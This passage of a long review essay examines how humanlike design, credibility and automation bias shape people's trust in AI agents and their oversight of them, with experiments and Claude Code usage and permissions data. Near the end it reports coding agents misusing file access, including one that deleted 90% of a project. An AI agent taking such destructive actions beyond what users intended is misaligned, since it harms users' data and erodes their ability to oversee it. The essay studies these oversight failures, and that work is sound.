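People with Iris rated their car higher on humanlike mental abilities than people in the plain self-driving car did (7.30 against 5.86 out of 10, d = 0.65). They were also calmer in the crash (d = 0.68) and blamed the car less for it (d = 0.44). Their trust was 0.48 standard deviations higher on a combined measure that included ratings and physical reactions. The difference was not significant on the ratings alone, which included willingness to give up control to the car.

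This is the classic positive result, but it has weaknesses. To measure humanlike abilities, participants rated how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. A driver could rate a good navigation system highly on most of these without thinking it humanlike. The ratings come close to measuring competence, so people who gave high ratings would naturally trust the car more. Calmness in a crash may also reflect a soothing voice rather than a belief that the car can drive. The study was small, and General Motors paid for part of it.

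The study also measured how long drivers looked away from the simulator, a better indicator of oversight than heart rate. Drivers looked away 2.8% of the time in the plain self-driving car and 2.7% with Iris. The humanlike features didn't make people less watchful, although they had little reason to look elsewhere during a six-minute drive.

### Robots advising on lethal force

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) studied a robot's advice in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. The robot randomly agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times and were never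 told whether they or the robot had been right.

In the main test of humanlike features, 423 people worked online with one of three robots. The first was a humanoid that used facial expressions and gestures and commented on the participant's choices. The second was a plain machine with a camera that spoke the same comments. The third, and least humanlike, was the same machine, but after introducing the task it showed its verdicts only in a text box.

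| Robot | Answers changed after the robot disagreed | Perceived anthropomorphism (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Talking humanoid | 67.9% | 2.61 |
| Talking machine | 68.9% | 2.54 |
| Machine with text box | 65.1% | 2.30 |

The humanoid body added nothing to the effect of speech. In an earlier experiment with 135 people, it also made no difference whether the humanoid was in the room or on a screen.

Speech seems to have added about three percentage points, but chance alone could easily produce a gap that size, given that each robot disagreed with its participants somewhat more than 800 times in total. Holbrook and colleagues do report a statistically significant effect, but it comes from a model that compares reactions to disagreement with reactions to agreement.

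The robots' shared influence was far larger than any difference between them. When a robot disagreed, people changed their answers about two-thirds of the time, and in those cases their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. They were only about 56% confident in their first answers, and on average they thought the robot was better at the task than they were. Those who rated the robot as more intelligent deferred to it more, but the humanoid wasn't rated significantly more intelligent than the others. Participants gave these ratings after the task, so some may have judged the robot intelligent because they had already followed it.

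People saw none of the robots in the experiment as purely mechanical. Even the one with the text box scored 2.30 out of 5 for humanlikeness. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people anthropomorphise by default and need mental effort to stop. If so, a demanding task would make every robot seem more human, and the comparison would underestimate the total influence of humanlikeness. It would still show how little a designer gains by adding a face.

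### A trust game in six countries

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz et al., 2025) reports two studies with 3,500 people in total. In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. All of them knew it was a chatbot. Afterwards, 68% rated it as humanlike and 75% as conscious.

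When asked to describe what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than one person in 200 mentioned consciousness. People wrote about how well the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their perspective (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). These counts are rough, because an AI model classified the answers and even the human coders often disagreed. But the contrast is so large that the 75% may mostly show how people respond when a questionnaire raises the idea of consciousness.

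The experiment on trust was the second study, with 400 people in each of six countries: Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The researchers used what people had said in the first study to create two sets of cues, and varied them independently:

- **Design.** The humanlike version had a name such as Alex, a human emoji, informal wording, and replies of varying speed and length. The machinelike version had a robot emoji and gave fast, neutral, uniform replies.
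- **Sociability.** The humanlike version was warm and empathetic, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The machinelike version kept to facts and the task.

On a five-point scale, the chatbot with both sets of humanlike cues scored 0.39 points higher for humanlikeness than the one with neither, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Each set alone added about 0.2 points. Ratings of the chatbot's intelligence and competence didn't change significantly.

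Participants then played a trust game with the chatbot, in which they could send it any part of 100 points worth real money. They knew that the chatbot's goal was to maximise its own points, but not how it would decide what to return.

People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most humanlike chatbot as to the least humanlike one (d = 0.002). A real effect can still produce a nonsignificant difference, so Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which ruled out a difference of 0.20 standard deviations or more in either direction. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were between 12 and 35 times more likely if the cues had no effect on trust than if they had one.

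Although the cues didn't lead people to entrust the most humanlike chatbot with more money, they did send it more messages (d = 0.25), so people had noticed its manner.

The four researchers wrote their analysis plan before collecting data, but an upload error left it unregistered. Three of them work for Google, which sells chatbots. The data and code are public, so others can check the result.

### Brazil and Japan

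An average effect close to zero could hide opposite effects in different countries. In Brazil, people who talked to humanlike chatbots reported more trust, more interest in using the AI again and a stronger tendency to see it as a friend. In Japan, all three ratings fell when the chatbot had a humanlike design without a sociable manner. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues speculate that familiarity with humanlike machines makes Japanese users quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic.

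These country differences are much less certain than the overall result. Each country had only about 100 people per version, enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.40 standard deviations. The country analysis also produces 108 estimates, because it compares three chatbots with the least humanlike one on six outcomes in six countries. At the usual 5% threshold, about five of those estimates would look significant even if the cues had no effect anywhere.

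The researchers call the country results exploratory and say they don't support definite conclusions about individual countries. Yet in the abstract they describe the effects as "culturally contingent" and draw lessons for regulation. Cultural differences in these effects are plausible and worth testing with larger national samples. For now, a vendor has little reason to expect a friendlier agent to affect trust differently in Brazil and Japan.

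### Eight versions of a financial adviser

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) tested human-like cues in a setting where a mistake could be expensive. They had 1,256 people, mostly Americans, ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot's picture was either a computer or a photograph of a man, its name was either a bot code or David, and its manner was either procedural or friendly. Each participant saw one of the eight possible combinations.

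| Change to the adviser | Increase in perceived humanlikeness (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Friendly manner instead of procedural | 0.18 |
| Photograph instead of computer image | 0.13 |
| "David" instead of a bot code | 0.005 |
| All three together | 0.35 |

The friendly manner had the clearest effect, the photograph had a borderline effect, and the name had no effect by itself. An adviser with David's name and photograph but a procedural manner scored slightly lower than the version with no humanlike cues. A mail agent's conversational style is therefore likely to matter more than whether the vendor gives it a human name like Sophie.

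Neither cognitive trust (confidence in the adviser's competence and reliability) nor affective trust (based on warmth and goodwill) differed significantly between the eight versions. But people who found the adviser more humanlike trusted it more. Perceived humanlikeness correlated with cognitive trust at 0.39 and with affective trust at 0.59.

### Why the correlation doesn't show that cues cause trust

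Reani and colleagues suggest that the cues work indirectly, by making the adviser seem more human, an impression that is associated with greater trust. But if David's friendly manner had raised trust in this way, the people who got the friendly version should have trusted it more. The experiment didn't find that they did.

The correlation mainly reflects differences between people rather than between designs. The researchers randomly assigned the cues but could not randomly assign people's impressions. Differences between the eight versions account for only 1.6% of the variation in perceived humanlikeness, and nearly all the rest is variation among people who saw the same version.

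The same people might give high ratings for both humanlikeness and trust for several reasons. Someone who likes AI may describe a chatbot as both natural and reliable. Trust may come first, so that a person who finds the advice sensible then sees the adviser as more like a human professional. Some people also just choose higher numbers on questionnaires. There is a hint of this in the data, because people who claimed more financial knowledge also rated the adviser as more humanlike, with a correlation of 0.26, and there is no obvious reason why knowing about investments would make a chatbot seem human.

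Two people might use the same mail agent differently. One enjoys using chatbots, finds the agent charming and lets it send replies. The other finds it artificial and reads every draft. In a survey of such users, perceived humanlikeness would correlate with trust, but giving the agent a warmer tone might not change how much the second person trusts it.

The paper's abstract says that anthropomorphism lowers the perceived risk of following the advice by increasing trust, but its discussion of limitations says that the analysis doesn't establish what causes what. The overall correlation between perceived humanlikeness and perceived risk was slightly positive, at 0.10, so people who found the adviser more humanlike thought that following its recommendation was, if anything, a little riskier.

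### How small an effect could the experiments find?

The correlation doesn't prove that cues affect trust, but the lack of a difference between the eight advisers doesn't prove that they have no effect. Suppose that the whole correlation of 0.39 were causal, and that the cues influenced trust only by making the adviser seem more human. The most humanlike version raised perceived humanlikeness by 0.35 standard deviations, so it should have raised cognitive trust by about

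0.35 × 0.39 ≈ 0.14 standard deviations

With eight versions, about 157 people saw each one. Using the usual 5% significance threshold, the smallest difference between two groups of that size that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is

2.8 × √(2 / 157) ≈ 0.32 standard deviations

The predicted effect is less than half of that. If it were real, a direct comparison of the most and least humanlike advisers would detect it only about 23% of the time. Pooling the versions doesn't solve this. Comparing all the friendly advisers with all the procedural ones puts 628 people on each side, which is enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.16. But manner alone changed perceived humanlikeness by only 0.18, which predicts a change in trust of 0.07. The experiment therefore makes a large effect of the cues unlikely but provides little evidence about a small one.

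The trust game gives a much more precise estimate. About 600 people talked to each version of the chatbot, so the 95% confidence interval around the estimate of 0.002 runs from roughly −0.11 to 0.12. The chatbot's cues raised perceived humanlikeness by about 0.32 standard deviations, almost as much as the adviser's did. Multiplying this by the correlation of 0.39 again gives a predicted effect on trust of about 0.13, just outside the interval. The margin is narrow, and the correlation comes from a different chatbot and a questionnaire, so an effect of perhaps 0.05 or 0.10 remains quite possible.

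Because the points were worth real money, the null result is also evidence against the idea that humanlike cues make people much more willing to risk something, at least after a short chat.

### Limits for AI agents

In the trust game, people judge whether a partner will share, not whether an agent will make mistakes, and a warm manner might affect one judgement and not the other. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that the cues failed to increase trust because they didn't make the chatbot seem more competent. The driving experiment fits this explanation, since the car with the voice scored higher on questions mostly about competence. Testing the explanation properly would require varying competence and humanlikeness separately.

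The conversations were also short, typed and low-stakes. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to someone seeking medical advice or emotional support in a crisis, and that a voice or a body might have stronger effects. All of their versions used GPT-4o, which is sociable by default, so even the factual one may have seemed fairly human. An experiment lasting a few minutes also can't establish whether an owner who uses the same agent for months would become attached to it or stop noticing its manner.

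Participants in the trust game did not let the AI act for them. They made one payment and knew the most they could lose, whereas permission to send mail is open-ended. The driving experiment was closer to delegation because participants could hand over the steering, but Waytz and colleagues don't report whether people with Iris left the automation on for longer. Their result is still a reason for caution about agents that speak. A mail agent that reads out its morning summary in a pleasant human voice is more like Iris than like a chatbot with a name and an emoji.

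## How the three influences combine

The common account is that automation bias, source credibility and humanlike cues together make users less vigilant. Testing this requires experiments that vary at least two of these influences at once. In the experiments below, systems advised people or analysed text for them, and people made the final decision.

### Adding up, acting in sequence or depending on each other

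The effects could add up. Suppose an inbox owner reads 80% of a plain mail agent's replies before they go out. An expert title alone lowers this to 70%, and a friendly manner alone lowers it to 75%. If the effects add up, the owner will read 65% of the replies from an agent with both.

The effects could also depend on each other. With both the expert title and the friendly manner, the figure might drop to 50% if friendliness persuades only when it comes from an apparent expert. Or it might stay at 70% if an owner who already thinks the agent is an expert ignores its manner.

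If the three influences act in sequence, the friendly manner would make the agent seem more expert or more honest, and the owner would check less as a result. This version fits the account best. Humanlike cues are features of the agent, credibility is the owner's opinion of it, and automation bias is a pattern in the owner's behavior, so it is natural to think that the cues lead to credibility and credibility leads to automation bias.

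An experiment with all four versions of the agent can show whether the effects depend on each other. The experimenter measures how much the friendly manner lowers checking when the agent has the title and how much when it doesn't. If the two figures match, the effects add together, and any difference between them is called an interaction. Because an interaction is a difference between two differences, random error affects it more, and detecting one takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. A small study that finds no interaction therefore doesn't show that the effects add together.

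To test whether an agent's manner affects checking through credibility, an experimenter has to block that step, for instance by telling every owner the agent's true accuracy. If the manner works only by making the agent seem more accurate, it should then stop affecting how much owners check. Testing every combination of title and manner can't show this sequence, because their effects can add up even when both work through credibility.

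Researchers more often measure people's opinion of the system and adjust for it statistically. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* describes an experiment in which presenting an adviser as human affected whether people accepted its advice only when the researchers controlled for its perceived competence. Such a result is hard to interpret because, if participants judged the adviser's competence after being assigned to a group, adjusting for that judgement undoes part of the randomisation.

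Effects also shrink with each step in a sequence, as the estimates for the humanlike financial adviser suggested. The final effect on checking could therefore be real but too small for most experiments to detect.

An older model of judgement gives a reason to expect some dependence. Birnbaum, Wong and Wong (1976) asked people to estimate the value of used cars from a standard "blue book" price and a friend's estimate. In the model, the source's credibility multiplies the effect of the estimate. If the friend's opinion gets half the weight, lowering the friend's estimate by $1,000 lowers the judgement by $500, but if it gets a fifth of the weight, the judgement falls by only $200. Credibility doesn't raise or lower the judgement by itself, so an agent's expert title should matter most when its message differs a lot from what the owner already thinks.

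### Credentials and mistakes

In Madhavan's dissertation, *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization* (2005), participants screened airline luggage with advice from a human or a machine. Advisers were presented as novices or experts, and each kind gave either more or less accurate advice. Participants depended more on a machine presented as a novice than on a human presented as one. But when advisers presented as experts made mistakes, dependence on the machine dropped significantly relative to dependence on the human. Participants nevertheless reported more trust in machines than in humans throughout. The dissertation appears to contain the work that Madhavan and Wiegmann published in 2007.

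Perhaps people expect an expert machine to be nearly perfect and find its mistakes more jarring. But Madhavan reports in a later paper that users of the "novice" machine were probably more sensitive when it made easy mistakes, such as missing an object they could plainly see. An expert label might therefore make some errors less damaging and others more so.

Other experiments don't settle the matter. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2023), people read simulated medical X-rays with support from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. They trusted the expert most and the novice least. Trust fell after failures and then recovered, and people forgave all three about equally. But the AI had no expert or novice label, so the experiment can't show whether credentials change how people react to a machine's mistakes. In *Who's the real expert here?* (Pearson,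 Geden and Mayhorn, 2019), participants chose routes for a military convoy with advice from a human and an automated adviser at the same time. They trusted the human more unless the machine had far better credentials.

A later luggage experiment, Madhavan's *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, has more detailed results. Forty students looked for knives in 400 X-ray images, a fifth of which contained one. They saw each image for four seconds, read an automated system's verdict, gave their own and learned whether they were right. The system was 70% accurate in one half of the task and 90% in the other. Half of the students received background information about how the system worked, including a warning that it was new and had not yet established its credibility.

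System accuracy and the background information appeared to have additive effects on trust ratings, with no significant interaction. Average trust was 6.72 with the more accurate system and 5.77 with the less accurate one. It was 6.90 among students with the background information and 5.59 among those without it.

Behaviour was different. When the 70%-accurate system reported no knife, students with the information agreed 74% of the time, compared with 63% for students without it. With the 90%-accurate system, the information made no significant difference. Madhavan suggests that the system's accuracy made up for the missing information. The information may also have had less room to increase agreement, since students already agreed with 85% of that system's "no knife" verdicts.

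The extra agreement may not have been a mistake. If the system was equally accurate on bags with and without knives, about 90% of its "no knife" verdicts were right even at the lower setting, because most bags had no knife. Following more of them could have made students more accurate overall, although in an airport a missed knife would matter far more than an unnecessary search. With only 40 students, there is only weak evidence for an interaction in behaviour (p = 0.037) and against one in trust.

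### Do people forgive a humanlike agent?

Humanlike cues might have little effect on initial trust but soften people's reaction to errors. *Almost Human* (De Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) tested this in three experiments in which a computer, an avatar or a human gave advice that gradually became less reliable. People lost trust in the more humanlike advisers more slowly, especially when they were uncertain. When the advisers also behaved in a humanlike way to repair trust, the differences between them largely disappeared.

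Gall and Stanton (2024) note in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less* that the humanlike advisers in that study also started with less trust, which could explain part of the slower decline. If trust in a computer falls from 8 to 3 and trust in a human adviser falls from 7 to 3, trust in the computer falls further only because it started higher.

A replication, *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl, 2024), found little sign of the effect. In it, 60 people guessed the meaning of 96 foreign words with recommendations from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. As the recommendations went from always right to always wrong, trust declined somewhat differently for each adviser, but there was little evidence that any of them was protected against the decline.

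*Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (2025) gives the idea more support. After an AI doctor failed, people reported more restored trust in a humanlike version than in a machinelike one (4.03 against 3.72, about a quarter of a standard deviation). The size of the difference varied with whether the failure was attributed to internal or external causes. This finding and de Visser and colleagues' results on repair suggest that what an agent does after an error may matter more than its face or voice. However, the study measured ratings, and a patient who reports forgiving an AI doctor might still get a second opinion.

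Gall and Stanton tested combinations of humanlike cues and rank, a kind of credential. In their air-traffic game, 31 people guided aircraft with recommendations from artificial teammates that looked human or mechanical and wore one, two or three stars to show rank. The odds of accepting a recommendation were about a third lower for mechanical teammates than for humanlike ones. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the odds were about 1.6 times as high for the lowest rank as for the highest. The effect of rank also differed between humanlike and mechanical teammates (interaction p = 0.004).

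That interaction is unreliable. Participants didn't see the higher-ranking teammates as more like leaders, so the stars may not have conveyed rank. The analysis also appears to treat about 8,200 decisions by 31 people as independent. Decisions by the same person tend to be similar, and ignoring this makes chance patterns look significant.

### When a humanlike voice is informative

*Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) separated a humanlike manner from the information it can convey. Ninety-three students identified 96 ships through a simulated periscope with help from a system called SAM, which was right half the time. SAM appeared as either a humanoid robot or a camera lens and had one of three voices. The first was monotone, and the second rose and fell at random, like a person sounding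 unsure and then sure. The third rose only on the wrong part of the answer, and students who heard it learned beforehand that a rising tone meant uncertainty.

| SAM's voice | Perceived humanlikeness | Trust rating | Ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | 0.93 | 4.55 | 2.06 |
| Random inflection | 1.65 | 4.90 | 2.16 |
| Informative inflection | 2.02 | 5.39 | 4.54 |

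Random inflection made SAM seem more human but barely changed students' sensitivity, meaning how well they chose which advice to accept, while informative inflection more than doubled it. The humanoid picture made no difference to trust, and the data favoured a model with no interaction between picture and voice by a factor of more than 50. But students who saw the humanoid rated SAM no more humanlike than those who saw the lens, so the experiment couldn't really test how a humanlike appearance combines with anything else.

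In this experiment, the inflection worked by signalling when to check, which made students more vigilant. The signal was also perfectly reliable, because SAM's voice rose whenever SAM was wrong. A mail agent that sounds hesitant only about mistakes it has detected could make its undetected mistakes more convincing.

Two other findings suggest that the effects of humanlike cues and competence on trust do depend on each other. In *Brains or Beauty* (2017), users in a question-answering task behaved trustingly towards reliable virtual agents only if the agents were also attractive. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* describes a study in which warmth increased trust in humanlike chatbots more than competence did, while competence mattered more in machinelike ones. If that holds for AI agents, a friendly manner would increase trust most in an agent that already seemed human.

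### Does an impression of ability spread?

A sequence could also start when a system displays what it can do. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* with 270 American Reddit users, who saw an AI assistant beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. The assistant displayed either one function (a summary) or three (topic tags, a summary and a fact-check), with or without a short explanation of its output.

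Showing three functions made people see the assistant as more versatile, by about 0.8 standard deviations. This was the only effect of either feature that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The explanation didn't make the assistant seem more intelligent, and no interaction between the two features came close to significance.

People's opinions were nevertheless closely linked. Those who thought the assistant versatile tended to think it intelligent, and those who thought it intelligent tended to find it more humanlike and trust it more. If each link were causal, the display should affect each of these opinions in turn. The expected effect on perceived intelligence is 0.78 × 0.595, or about 0.47 standard deviations. The other predictions in the table were calculated the same way, using the published coefficients for each link.

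| Opinion of the assistant | Effect predicted by the chain (standard deviations) | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Like a person | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Able to do the task | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Honest and principled | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Has the user's interests in mind | 0.23 | 0.08 |

All five measured effects are smaller than predicted, as one would expect if some of the links reflect general enthusiasm for AI. But each measured effect has a margin of error of about 0.25, so the chain could still be real. The data also can't show the chain's direction, because participants answered all the questions in one survey. Mao and colleagues' model runs from intelligence to humanlikeness, whereas the common account runs from humanlikeness to credibility.

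Once perceived intelligence was taken into account, people who found the assistant more humanlike were more likely to think it had their interests in mind, but no more likely to think it competent. If the link is causal, humanlikeness may affect people's trust in an agent's intentions more than their trust in its competence. An owner might then still check a humanlike agent's arithmetic but not wonder whose instructions it is following.

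Mao and colleagues recommend varying ability and humanlike presentation independently. No known experiment varies all three influences with an agent that takes actions, though one may exist. Such an experiment could use eight versions of a mail agent, combining an expert or plain title, a friendly or neutral manner, and evidence that is easy or laborious to check. The ease of checking would stand in for automation bias, which experimenters can't vary directly. The experimenters would show each participant one harmful action among many harmless ones, and record whether the participant opened the evidence and whether they refused the action.

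### A model of learning from an agent's record

A simple model shows how the influences could reinforce each other over time. It is an invented illustration and doesn't come from any study. Suppose someone starts using an unfamiliar mail agent and, after n tasks without noticing an error, expects it to get the next one wrong with probability

1 / (10 + n)

The user starts as if they had already seen one error in ten tasks. Biswas and colleagues describe a standard way of modelling beliefs in which imagined successes and failures represent a person's starting belief. A second user, whose agent comes from a trusted name, starts as if they had seen one error in 50 tasks, so after n further tasks without an error their expected error rate is 1 / (50 + n).

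Both users stop checking when the expected error rate falls to 1%, the checking rule's threshold when an error costs $50 and a 25-cent check catches half of all errors. The first user stops after 90 tasks and the second after 50, so the trusted name replaced 40 tasks' worth of evidence.

Suppose the agent actually gets 4% of tasks wrong. The table shows the chance that each user notices no errors and stops checking on schedule.

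| Share of errors the user's checks catch | Unfamiliar agent (90 tasks) | Trusted name (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 16% | 36% |
| One in ten | 70% | 82% |

A user who believes they catch half of the errors but has begun to skim will probably conclude that the agent is safe. They count each missed error as a success, so careless checking produces false evidence of reliability. The problem gets worse once they stop checking. If the first user also counts unread replies as successes, then after 1,000 tasks they will expect an error rate of about 0.1%. The real rate is still 4%, and about 36 of the 910 unread replies were wrong.

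A more careful user would ignore unread replies and count each check that finds no error as roughly half a success, because a check would miss half of the errors. They would then need about 180 checks with an unfamiliar agent, or 100 with one that has a trusted name.

Humanlike cues could enter the model by changing how much a noticed error counts. Normally, one noticed error doubles the expected rate to 2 / (10 + n), and the first user has to keep checking until task 190. But if the agent apologises warmly and the user treats the mistake as half an error, the rate becomes 1.5 / (10 + n) and they stop checking at task 140. The cues therefore have no effect in this model until the user notices an error, which may be one reason why they didn't increase trust in short chats where nothing went wrong. Nobody has tested this explanation.

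The evidence for the model is uneven. Biswas and colleagues found that people revise their beliefs about an AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should, and that these beliefs affect whether they accept its output. If each clean task moved the two users half as far, they would stop checking after 180 and 100 tasks, and the trusted name would lead to 80 fewer checks instead of 40. Beliefs also carried over to new kinds of work. When people's final estimate of the AI's accuracy on one kind of work was ten percentage points higher, their starting estimate for the next was three or four points higher. A good record with newsletters could therefore lead people to check contracts less.

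A translation study gives some support to the assumption that missed problems don't reduce trust. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people an original text beside either an easy-to-read AI translation or one revised to preserve more of the original. With simple stories, people rated the more faithful version higher and trusted the system more. With difficult literary and philosophical prose, neither ratings nor trust differed reliably, even though the original was on the screen.

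There is no direct evidence that people stop checking at a fixed threshold, and they may well check less and less instead. The evidence that humanlike cues soften the response to errors is mixed. A trusted name also may not work like a longer good record. In the model, such a name always reduces the effect of an error, but Madhavan's "expert" machines lost more trust after mistakes than "expert" humans did. A user so disappointed by a trusted agent's first mistake that they counted it as three errors would keep checking until task 350, well after the user of the unfamiliar agent had stopped.

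## How much latitude people give agents

If people learn from an agent's record, those who have used it longer should give it more latitude. Usage data from Claude Code fit this prediction, but they don't show that trust is the reason. Most of the evidence comes from software developers using agents that take actions, and the rest comes from an experiment with students and a survey about hypothetical agents.

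### Auto-approve and interruptions

Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that its customers had built on its models. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. Those who had reached 750 sessions turned it on in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions stopped it in 5% of turns (single stretches of work), while more experienced users stopped it in about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

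The averages at 50 and 750 sessions describe different groups, because many people never reach 750. Everyone in the auto-approve analysis signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February had averaged at least five a day. These heavy users may have been unusual from the start. If people who used auto-approve from the start were 2.7 times as likely as others to reach 750 sessions, the share using auto-approve would rise from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their habits.

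The two trends may also involve different people. Some experienced users might auto-approve everything and walk away, while others approve each action and interrupt often. If experienced users give the agent longer jobs, they also have more chances to interrupt each turn, so a higher interruption rate per turn needn't mean closer attention.

### Longer runs and harder tasks

Anthropic also measured how long Claude Code worked before stopping. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, nearly doubled from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds.

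The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models were not the only cause, and suggests that heavy users were also building trust and attempting more ambitious work. But people may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, and the company plotted a seven-day average, which would blur any jump. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled.

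Anthropic sees a "deployment overhang", meaning models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares the longest turns with an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that the numbers aren't directly comparable. An agent might do five hours of human work in 40 minutes, and a 50% success rate is a poor reason to leave it unsupervised.

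Anthropic counted the tool calls (individual actions) made by agents its customers had built. A person was involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Claude classified the calls and sometimes mistakenly identified human involvement, so both figures are upper limits.

Trust probably doesn't explain this gap, since people have more reason to doubt an agent on a hard task than on an easy one. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more latitude anyway.

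### Standing permissions

Users also give agents more latitude by saving standing permissions as rules in settings files. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line had written such a rule. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can run whatever code the agent writes, so allowing them permits nearly everything. It is unclear from the announcement whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with rules. The share of users with rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

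A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode, which drops almost all checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a command. The 62% therefore includes people who gave up much less oversight, such as those who only stopped approving a command that lists files. Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing manual approval with automated review, so it had an interest in showing that users were already avoiding approval prompts.

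UpGuard (2026), a security company, examined 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public repositories on GitHub:

| Allowed without asking | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Deleting files | 22.2% |
| Exchanging data with any web address through the program curl | 21.3% |
| Sending code to a remote repository | 19.7% |
| Running any Python code | 14.5% |

Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule forbidding anything. Developers usually keep these files private, so those who publish them may be less careful than most. Each file also covers only one project.

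People sometimes grant these permissions without meaning to. UpGuard explains that when a user keeps approving similar actions, Claude Code offers to write a rule, which has to be broad enough to cover the next variation. A developer who is tired of approving downloads from one website may end up allowing downloads from any website, and the rule stays in place after the job is finished. Similarly, someone tired of approving replies like "Thanks, received" might click a button that lets their mail agent send anything.

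### Fatigue and deadlines

People may give agents latitude because they are tired of approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness. The user's review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the approval prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action. Among the reports that showed whether the damage could be repaired, 40% described a permanent loss of at least some data.

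Zhong and colleagues attribute the use of auto-approve to fatigue, because users would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Willison also considers confirmation fatigue real. But the reports are better evidence of what users had switched off than of why. In one case, a user disabled protection against deletion so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. That user may have been neither tired nor especially trusting.

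The reports also can't show how much auto-approve increases the risk. That would require knowing how many sessions with and without it caused no damage, and people rarely post about those.

Developers' own accounts support the idea of fatigue more directly. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful with requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another, with three hours to deliver some work, said, "I'm not going to read anything." *Let the Agent Do It?* concludes that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as evidence of what a user wants, since people may approve requests out of habit or to meet a deadline.

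Usage records don't easily show whether people turn to auto-approve out of fatigue or trust. Each session with a reliable agent gives users more reason to trust it and more prompts to answer, so auto-approval should rise with experience under either explanation. A company could test this by halving the number of prompts for some users while keeping the agent's performance the same. If fatigue is the main cause, those users should turn to auto-approve more slowly than the others.

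In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Those who knew of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices more often approved actions without looking closely than those who did not. If trust were the main influence on how much latitude people give agents, one would expect such knowledge to make them more careful. However, heavy use could also explain the result, because developers who use agents all day probably both hear about more incidents and face more prompts.

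The survey also found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote still often approved at least one type of action without close review. They may see the code as the product and the commands as a means of producing it, but a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the code.

### Default settings

The same person can give agents different amounts of latitude just by using different products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares when products require the user's approval. Claude Code's default at the time was to require approval for individual actions, whereas Codex let the agent act freely inside a sandbox and required approval only for actions that would cross its boundary. Zhong and colleagues found that Codex and Cursor let the agent change any file in a project without approval, while Claude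 Code required approval first. A developer who switches from Claude Code to Cursor therefore gives the agent more latitude from the first day, before having any new reason to trust it.

Many people never change the agent settings they are given. A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said agentic mode was the default, so "I just use that." Another couldn't choose the agent's configuration because a different team had set it up.

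Defaults also affect the trend with experience. Until August 2026, new users of Claude Code started with manual approval, so changing the setting could only give the agent more latitude. Suppose that 20% of users begin with auto-approve, and that in each session every other user has a 1 in 2,600 chance of turning it on for good, perhaps because they learn that it exists. After 750 sessions, about 40% would be using it, even if their trust had never changed. The example is invented, but it shows that a small chance of switching in each session is enough to produce the increase that Anthropic observed.

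### Better models and closer monitoring

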